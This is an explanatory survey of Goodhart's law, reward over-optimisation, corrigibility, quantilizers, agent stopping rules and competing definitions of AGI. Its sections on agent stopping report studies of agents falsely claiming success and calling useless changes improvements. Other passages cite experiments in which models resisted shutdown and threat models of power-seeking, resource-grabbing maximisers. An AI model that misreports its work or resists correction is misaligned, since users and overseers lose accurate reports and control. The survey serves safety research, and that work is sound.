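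In one of his examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20, and neither happiness nor beauty can be negative. Maximising the proxy gives a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0. If both start at 3, the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, so in that case even unlimited optimisation of an incomplete objective is slightly better than no optimisation.

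Neth proposes a condition for when optimizing an incomplete objective makes the world worse. The objective must omit a feature that is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. A system that ignored human health would meet this condition, but one that ignored the colour of office carpets probably would not. The result concerns the long run and does not include an estimate of how soon the decline would begin.

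The forum post *Chaining the evil genie* argues that early general AI could be made safe by adding constraints to its objective. It claims that each constraint raises the level of ability a system would need to take over the world, and that designers could add enough of them to put that level far above what early systems could do. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually rule out a particular failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. Their theorem assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy, so it doesn't refute the post's argument about weaker systems. But if constraints work only because a system is too weak to get around them, they become less reliable as it improves.

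### Can people correct the objective later?

The bound applies to an objective the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want by receiving feedback on its behaviour, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning from the environment. In the example with a million groups of outcomes, an agent that first found out which group was possible could ask about only that group, which would reduce the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. This works only if the agent asks before it does anything irreversible and people can judge the options it describes.

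More feedback can also repeat the same mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people's choices reflect both what they want for its own sake and what they expect to be useful. Someone may choose money because of what it can buy, but an agent that learns to value money itself might hoard it. The paper proves in a small example that even slight confusion between means and ends can lead to severe misalignment.

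Another approach is *corrigibility*, which means keeping a system open to correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents this as an alternative to writing down all of human morality. It proves that an agent can be corrigible in a simplified game with an off switch, and extends the result to longer tasks with a limit on the probability of a safety violation. That limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its safety objectives and how well it plans. Corrigibility covers much less than all of human value, but developers still have to specify it and train a model to satisfy it.

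### Does training produce what the objective asks for?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, question whether even a perfect objective would be enough. They criticise the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. They identify three errors that separate the trained model from the best possible one:

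- **Approximation error** arises because a model of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution.
- **Estimation error** arises because developers train on a limited set of examples, which may differ from the cases the model meets later.
- **Optimisation error** arises because training usually ends before it finds the best parameters for those examples.

Suppose the best possible spam filter would misclassify 1% of future mail. The best filter a particular network could represent might misclassify 1.5%, the version that best fits the training examples 2.5%, and the version that training produces 2.7%. The three errors are the successive differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points.

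Maier and colleagues say that none of these errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be, because they measure it on new cases, where early stopping often improves a model by preventing overfitting. If the filter had stopped at 2.2% instead of 2.7%, its optimisation error would be −0.3 points. The total can't be negative, because no filter beats the best possible one, so their conclusion that real models almost never satisfy their objective exactly still holds.

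That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a chess program can fall short of perfect play and still beat every human. Estimation error is the most worrying of the three, because it can change which pattern a model learns. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to associate insects with leaves and then fails to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

The assumption also matters for the first argument, because Marklund and colleagues' agent maximises its proxy. They note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters that does not explicitly optimise anything. Some researchers worry that such a model might still behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Marklund and colleagues say future work should establish when these systems are safe.

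### The gap between the objective and the intent

Even a model that satisfied its objective perfectly might not do what its developers want. Maier and colleagues point out that preferences are vague and depend on context, and that people disagree about ideas such as ethical behaviour. A reward model trained on people's judgements has the same three kinds of error as any other model. The objectives of different training stages can also partly conflict.

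A single person's preferences may not fit a formula either. Experiments have found that people systematically violate the standard axioms of rational choice, which their choices must satisfy for a utility function to describe them. This supports the claim that no complete objective can be written down, but it complicates the rest of Maier and colleagues' argument, which uses mathematical results that assume a true goal with a definite value for every model. If no such goal exists, those results can only be approximations.

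### Thin and heavy tails

The results concern a measured score that equals the true goal plus an error. They depend on the *tail* of a distribution, which describes how common extreme values are. Extreme values are rarer in a thin-tailed distribution, such as height, than in a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth. If two random adults have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall, but if two have a combined wealth of $10 billion, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

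Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define a quantity X as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. This means the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. With a heavy tail in which P(X > x) = 1/x², an error greater than 2x is only four times rarer than one greater than x, however large x is.

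*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when someone keeps only the candidates with the highest measured scores. In one of its settings, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error in the score has a heavy tail and doesn't depend on quality. The next table gives an example in which the error is always at least 0.01 and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.01/x)³.

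| Candidates kept | Lowest score kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 20,000 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560,000 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 90 million | 5 | 0.56 |

Selection works very well at first. But a candidate with a score of 5 must have an error of at least 4, since its quality can't exceed 1, and an error that large is almost as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one. The average quality therefore falls back towards 0.5, so the effort of selecting is wasted, though the result is no worse than choosing at random.

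For small heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. It can be cautious. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.9996, so the limit is about 3%, but quality keeps improving until only about the top 0.9% are kept.

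### When the error depends on the goal

In most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's settings, the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption in two settings. The table shows results from both papers.

| True goal | Error | Goal under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off |
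| Between 0 and 1 | Heavy tail, independent | Rises, then falls back to its average |
| Heavy tail | Thinner tail than the goal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential, never below 0 | Heavy tail, larger when the goal is low | Falls towards 0, its minimum |
| No lower limit | Heavy tail, heaviest for the worst outcomes | Falls without limit |

The harm is unlimited only in the last case, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang built to show how bad things could get. That case could resemble a safety test that is fairly accurate for ordinary systems but occasionally gives an extremely dangerous one an excellent score.

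Maier and colleagues conclude from these papers that the result depends mainly on the relative thickness of the tails, and that a heavier tail in the error makes matters worse. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, a thinner tail makes matters worse. The expected goal eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the lowest score kept and a higher b means a thinner tail. Raising m tenfold then divides the expected goal by about 100 if b is 3, and by about 10,000 if b is 5.

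Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selection keeps raising a normally distributed goal if the error is also normal and varies less than the goal. Their formula also implies that selection can lower the goal if the error varies more. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so errors tend to be higher for worse candidates. Each extra point of measured score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point.

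Kwa and colleagues studied the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored random text and text from a language model, and also searched for text with unusually high rewards. One test on random text was ambiguous, but the rewards mostly appeared to have thin tails, which suggests that the errors do too. Yet experiments with other reward models have shown clear over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on an answer's true quality, though those other models might also have heavier tails.

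They also proved that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent the problem when errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in 100 million replies, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of a million. A model that gave this answer once in 10,000 replies would gain 100 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be less than 0.001.

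Capping the reward limits how much any single answer can earn, and scores from verifiers and rubrics usually have a cap already. But the gap between an answer's score and its true value can still be huge if the answer would do enormous harm. A dangerous plan could get the full score of 1, however much damage it would do.

### Should developers set a limit in advance?

Maier and colleagues' case for a limit has four steps:

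1. The objective will always differ from what people want.
2. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tails of the error or know in advance where more optimisation becomes harmful.
3. General-purpose systems that act on their own may learn to preserve themselves, gain resources and resist correction, because these help with many different goals.
4. Past that point, people might lose control of the system permanently and be unable to repair the mistake.

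They conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so it can't improve beyond a certain level.

The second step is less secure than it appears because, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the tail results are proved only for specific distributions. They call the harmful case a "plausible default", arguing that the error can grow in any of the many ways the objective leaves open, which makes a thin tail unlikely. This argument is a reason for concern, but it is not a measurement of the tail. In small experiments, researchers have predicted the peak for a larger reward model, although they had a second model to stand in for the true goal.

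The third step is also disputed. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that capable systems would necessarily seek power, but also experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown. If this step is wrong, over-optimisation might produce a disappointing system that developers could retrain or switch off.

Nobody can be sure that a particular limit on optimisation is low enough without knowing where optimisation becomes dangerous. Maier and colleagues' argument supports less optimisation in general, but it does not specify a number of training steps, model size or level of ability at which to stop.

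Stopping also has a downside. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without bound if errors have thin tails and don't depend on the goal, and if there is no upper limit on how good the results can be. Any fixed stopping point would then give up an unlimited amount of value. These assumptions are unrealistic, but a stopping point could still delay useful work such as medical research.

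Neth describes a more flexible alternative, "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it exactly. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy. With AI, it also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

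The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on whether people could notice a failure in time and reverse it. If a model starts writing padded answers, its developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a preset limit would give up value for little protection. But suppose a failure would be irreversible, and that stopping now is worth 1, while continuing is worth 2 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. Continuing then has the higher expected value only if the chance of failure is below about 1%. The theorems don't provide that probability for any real system, and developers and their critics could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

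## How does an AI agent decide that an open-ended task is finished?

The rules of chess determine when a game is over, but the instruction "improve this report" doesn't specify when to stop, and an agent can always find another sentence to change.

### Is one more step worth its cost?

Under the theory of *optimal stopping*, an agent should generally continue while the expected gain from more work exceeds the penalty for doing it. For example, a right answer might be worth 1 point, while each step of work subtracts 0.03.

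| Steps taken | Chance of a right answer | Gain from the last step | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The agent should take the first step, which gains 0.04, but not the second, which gains only 0.02.

This assumes that later steps bring no larger gains. If a third step raised the chance to 0.95, the net value after three steps would be 0.86, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would stop too soon. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, explains that looking one step ahead is optimal when a problem is *monotone*, meaning that once the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be either. Research often isn't monotone, because an agent can search for an hour without success and then find the one document it needs.

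Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to an agent's own thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it makes that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so some methods use only the immediate benefit.

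To use the rule, an agent has to estimate how good its current answer is, how much another step would change it, and what the step would cost. It also needs to know how much quality is worth. If a right answer is worth $100 and a step costs $3, the second step in the table isn't worth taking because it gains only $2. If a right answer is worth $200, the same step gains $4 and is worth taking.

With a report, it may not even be clear whether a revision made it better or worse. Suppose an AI judge gives three successive drafts 7.0, 7.4 and 7.6 out of 10. The scores don't show whether the final gain of 0.2 points is worth a dollar, and a reader who prefers short reports may think the third draft is worse than the second.

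### Learning when to stop reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and often continue after they have found the answer. Two methods from 2026 train a system to stop the reasoning earlier.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal stopping directly to a model's reasoning. The reward for stopping is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ for each token of reasoning. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning after every paragraph, made it answer, and checked the answer against a key. They then used these results to train a small addition to the model to decide when to stop.

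Many earlier methods stop when the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Suppose two unfinished solutions each have a 10% chance of being right, but one needs only one more step to reach the answer and the other can't be taken any further. A confidence threshold treats them identically, while OS-Pruner's objective favours continuing only the first. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best threshold can do worse than the optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

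The next table shows how much OS-Pruner shortened each model's reasoning and how accuracy changed, in percentage points. The results for each model are from the setting with the best combined score for length and accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% shorter, −0.7 | 61% shorter, +0.7 | 7% shorter, −0.9 |
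| GPT-OSS-20B | 20% shorter, −0.7 | 35% shorter, −2.9 | 6% shorter, −1.5 |
| DRPO-7B | 19% shorter, −0.5 | 26% shorter, +0.1 | 54% shorter, −7.5 |

On AIME, two of the models kept most of their reasoning, which makes sense because hard problems need it. The third, which its developers had already trained to reason briefly, lost about a sixth of its accuracy.

In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a stop safe if the model's answer at that point matches the one it would give after its full reasoning. A small classifier learns to predict this from signals such as how often the leading answer has changed. The researchers then trained the model to propose its own stopping points, which the classifier accepts or rejects.

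ESTAR cut the average length from 4,799 tokens to 1,290 on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions and two of mathematics problems, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. On one medical set, the average length fell from 2,732 tokens to 388, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. When a settled answer is wrong, the full reasoning would have led to the same mistake.

Both teams tested their methods only on questions with answer keys. OS-Pruner's tests covered only mathematics, while a lighter version of ESTAR also did well on difficult multiple-choice science questions. ESTAR's classifier might be easier to adapt to open-ended work, since checking whether an answer has settled doesn't require a key. Someone would still have to define when two drafts of a report count as the same answer, because drafts are hardly ever identical.

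### When another round does damage

Too much reasoning mostly wastes tokens, but too much revision can ruin good work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula for the expected gain from one more round of repair:

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

A repair changes the probability that the answer is right by (1 − b)α − bβ, where b is the probability that the current answer is right, α is the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β is the chance that it breaks a right one. If b is 0.8, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the change is 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, so the agent should stop even if the repair uses no resources. With these values of α and β, repair helps only while b is below α/(α + β), or 0.75.

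In a deliberately unfavourable test on school mathematics, forcing a small model through five rounds of repair cut its accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. Wu and colleagues' stopping method made an average of 0.72 repairs and reached 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making none. In a more favourable set-up, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, so no fixed number of rounds suits both cases.

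The method also needs a reasonably good verifier to estimate b. When the verifier's verdicts were almost unrelated to correctness, the method let accuracy fall from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler rule, which kept the old answer unless the new one received at least five more votes out of eight, held accuracy at 79.3%. The tasks were all checkable, and the researchers estimated α and β from up to 300 labelled repairs, data that someone improving a single report doesn't have.

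*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment with a task closer to "improve this report". An agent was asked to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up, and simulated users then visited each version. In all 54 rounds, the agent claimed that its change was an improvement, but 56% of the changes brought no gain or reduced sign-ups.

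Each run had six rounds and began with about 33 sign-ups. The table shows the average results for three ways of deciding which changes to keep.

| Who or what accepts a change | Highest level reached | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI judge that reads the files | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's own judgment, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a testimonial and other familiar marketing devices, lowered them to 91, so the agent would have done better to stop after the third change.

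The stronger judge could see every word of the site, but not how users would react to it. In a second task, success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, and the same judge accepted no useless changes. An agent can likewise check whether a report has the section that its user requested, but it may need to test the report on readers to find out whether they understand it better.

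This was a small pilot with three runs per condition, and the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users responded. The 56% is therefore not an estimate for real websites. The measured number was also a proxy, and it rose when the agent removed email verification, which could let in false sign-ups.

### How often do agents stop at the wrong time?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,642 records of runs by seven systems in which several AI agents work together. Of the failures labelled in those records, 12.4% involved agents that were unaware of their stopping conditions, 6.2% stopping too soon, and 9.1% checking a result incorrectly. In one example, a chess program passed superficial checks but still had bugs.

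*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold. By this definition, someone must state those conditions before anyone can judge whether an agent stopped improving a report too soon.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a household simulation to help distinguish failing to complete a task from failing to report the result correctly. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The models saw only camera images and had to report when they had finished. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the right result at similar rates, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But Doubao also reported the result correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL, which often ran out of steps without reporting anything. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made false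 reports.

Newer models still make false claims of success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave three models 75 attempts each at controlling a robot by writing code. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 34.2%, and a third model in 26.8%. Users see the claims without knowing which attempts failed. The paper's counts imply that about 5% of Astra's claims of success were false, compared with about 27% for each of the others.

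False claims are also common in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations, in which an agent might say that it had issued a refund when the database showed none. Such claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations. They made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the result independently. Other differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

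AI judges were poor at detecting these false claims. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would pick out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on new tasks, but Advani recommends calibrating such detectors for each field and using them only to select cases for closer checks.

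The reporting system can itself end runs at the wrong time. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to mark their progress in each message. There, 1.6% of runs ended because the agent claimed completion too early, and another 22.7% ended because the marker was missing.

### Tests, budgets and questions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving an agent several independent stopping conditions, including when it has a verified result, reaches a step limit (typically 20 to 50), runs out of time or money, or makes no progress over several steps. Only a verified result counts as success. An agent that is stuck should save its work and hand the task over to a person or a supervising system.

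**Acceptance tests** turn part of an open-ended task into a checkable one. For a report, they might require a summary, a source for every figure and no more than 3,000 words. A further rule can require the agent to show evidence that it has met each requirement. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this rule by starting agents from unfinished work. None of the 66 runs with the rule stopped prematurely, while 40 of 66 did under the comparison method. The paper cautions that the improvement involves trade-offs.

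A report can pass all of its tests and still mislead readers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a more general limit on testing agents that propose changes to themselves. If the proposals can be any program and can adapt to the test, no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. Limiting the number of proposals and the length of each evaluation removes this limit, but the guarantee then covers only the score that the test measures.

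**Budgets** stop an agent regardless of its progress, just as they stop an evolutionary search. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) points out that without a budget or another stopping rule, a loop can keep working on an unsolvable problem until the money runs out. But a budget can still allow five rounds of repair when the first was already harmful. A detector that looks for repeated or shrinking edits may miss an agent that keeps making new but useless changes.

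An agent told to improve a report can ask the user what "improve" means. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want a shorter report or a more detailed one, and choosing wrongly would lose 0.4 of the task's value. A question that settles the matter prevents an average loss of 0.2, so it is worth asking if the interruption loses less than that. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the labelled failures. Asking works less well when users don't know what they want until they see it, or can't tell whether the finished report is accurate. Asking about every sentence also leaves the user with much of the work.

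### Satisficing

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option, because they lack the time and information to compare every option. Instead they *satisfice*, meaning they set an acceptable level and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide on a price and accept the first offer at or above it. Simon suggested that the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

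In the example with chances of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86, an agent with a level of 0.83 would stop after one step, which is also the optimal choice. It would not have to predict the gain from the second step. With a level of 0.90, it might never stop unless it lowered the level.

Some economists reply that satisficing is optimal stopping that accounts for the time and effort of searching, since a well-chosen level of acceptable quality balances these against the gains. But calculating that level requires much of the information that people lack, which is why Simon proposed a simpler rule. A user can set the level for a report without defining a full scale of quality, for instance by asking for one that a new employee could follow. The agent still has to judge whether its draft meets that description.

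### The million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a goal with a clear end doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. Suppose an agent's only aim is to maximise the probability that it has made exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain of the number, because its sensors or memory may be faulty. Another count might raise its confidence slightly above 99.9999%. In terms of optimal stopping, a further count has no downside for an agent with no other aim, so even a tiny gain in confidence justifies it. The agent could therefore use more and more resources to check.

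Designers could add a penalty for each count. If the penalty were 0.001, the agent would stop once another count raised the probability by less than that. This works only for what the designers penalize. An agent penalized for using its own electricity but not other people's would have a reason to use other people's.

Another reply is to make the agent satisfice, for example by accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objected that this doesn't rule out extreme plans. Making the paperclips in an ordinary factory would meet the threshold, but so would seizing every factory in the country, and the rule gives the agent no reason to choose the ordinary plan.

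Bostrom's argument about endless checking applies to agents that maximise a single quantity, which today's agents don't clearly do. In many of the failures measured in 2026, agents claimed success when a simple check would have shown otherwise. Agents that carried on too long often seem to have missed that the task was complete. The argument could still hold for a more capable maximiser, but it explains current failures poorly.

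### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each was in the base distribution. If q is 10% and an editor might write 1,000 equally likely versions of a report, the quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random.

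This limits the expected harm, even if nobody can measure the harm:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution) / q

The limit holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. In the earlier example, an agent has a million ordinary strategies and one loophole that scores highest but has a terrible true value. A maximiser always chooses the loophole, while a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses it about once in 100,000 times.

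The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human workers would cause a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 10% could cause one in every 100, a tenfold increase. The increase can be larger when an agent makes many choices. With the same q, ten separate choices could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the method once to a whole plan limits the increase to tenfold, but requires a safe distribution of whole plans.

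Safety also limits how good the results can be. If only one in 1,000 of the editor's versions is excellent and the score ranks it first, a quantilizer with q = 10% still picks it only 1% of the time. Lowering q to 0.1% guarantees an excellent version but raises the limit on expected harm to 1,000 times the base level. A quantilizer doesn't have to keep searching for the best possible report, but its designers have to choose q based on how much harm they would accept for a better report.

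## When is a general-purpose system good enough?

A company building a general-purpose system also needs a way to tell when it has reached its overall goal, which many developers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A stopping criterion works best if two observers who see the same evidence would agree on whether a system has met it. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" that AGI was reached.

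Some proposed tests have results that anyone could check, so observers would easily agree on whether a system had passed. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to make coffee in a stranger's house. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. But a machine that makes coffee may be unable to translate a letter, and an AI could make $1 million through a lucky bet. Definitions of AGI cover much more than these tests, so observers have more to disagree about.

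### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition depends on how one adds up the work. Suppose an economy has three occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Office work | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Software | 10 | 6 | 60 |

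Office work and software account for two-thirds of the pay but only 40% of the workers, so an AI that outperforms people at both outperforms them at most of the work if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of workers. If competition from AI then cut total pay in those two occupations by 90%, they would make up only a sixth of all pay, and the same AI would no longer outperform people at most of the work measured by pay.

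In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Its levels above "No AI" are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, while a virtuoso system matches the top 1%. As Scientific American points out, the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to measure the human standard.

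The choice of tasks can change a system's level by several steps. Suppose a system reaches the top 1% on 60 of 100 tasks and falls below the median on the other 40, which makes it a virtuoso on this list. Adding 30 more tasks on which it falls below the median would reduce its share of top results to 46%, and it would no longer even be competent.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more detailed test in 2025. They define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

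Equal weights are as debatable here as in any composite index, but they affect only scores below 100%. Under any weights, a system must get full marks for every ability to score 100%. Observers would still have to agree on the tests for each ability and on what a well-educated adult can do.

People can agree on a test and still dispute whether a system has passed it. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the industry had reached AGI for many tasks. According to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Nvidia had also announced a score of 100% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Its system ran Claude Opus 5 with a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirected it when it got stuck in a loop. These additions raised the score from about 30% to 100% without changing the model's parameters. François Chollet, who created the test, replied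 that a perfect score on the public demonstration puzzles was not a perfect score on the benchmark. Observers therefore have to agree on which puzzles count and whether they are judging the model alone or together with the software around it.

A few days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Observers cannot check Brockman's statement because he named no test that a system outside the "AGI era" would fail.

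### Is generality the wrong target?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that developers should stop aiming for generality. They want a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and say that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. They fault OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks to apply it.

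Their main argument is that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers easily beat him. People think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people. Similarly, people notice the tasks they can learn and overlook the many they can't, such as navigating by echoes as some animals do.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without limits, but those limits matter more to someone choosing a system to do a job.

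Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out one system that is good at most of the work people want done. Specialising also helps less when learning carries over between tasks, as it did from chat to mathematics in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Still, a hospital that needs only an X-ray reader may get better value from a specialised system.

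One proposed alternative to AGI is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that they can do and to fill gaps in human skills. Its proponents suggest measuring it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This measure is clearer for any one task, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks are important and how to combine the results. If one system learns eight of ten tasks in a day and another learns all ten in a week, speed alone doesn't determine which is more adaptable.

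### Whose priorities does a definition reflect?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choosing a definition of AGI means choosing values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept because people who use the word both describe behaviour and judge it to be good. A definition based on economic value implies that other work is less important. Leaving out physical tasks favours mental over manual work and can influence which machines companies build.

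Morris and colleagues rejected economic value as the only standard and wanted to include things people value that are harder to measure. This may help their scale describe human ability better, but it also makes it harder to agree on a result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want such choices to involve the public rather than be left to large companies.

Choosing what to test involves values, but the results can still be measured. People may disagree about whether a driving test should include parallel parking, but once it does, two examiners can usually agree on whether the car hit the kerb. Many definitions of AGI leave open both what to test and how to judge the result, so people who argue about whether AGI has arrived may disagree about what matters, what a system can do, or both.

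### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, except for AGI. For several years, this large business deal therefore depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through successive agreements. The contract became public during a court case between Musk and Altman, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI almost the same way as OpenAI's charter.

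| Agreement | What determined the outcome | Could two observers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not without deciding how to count the work |
| 2023 | Systems can generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | More easily, but the "ability" to earn profits requires a forecast |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | They could agree on what the panel decided |
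| April 2026 | Payments and licences end on fixed dates | Yes |

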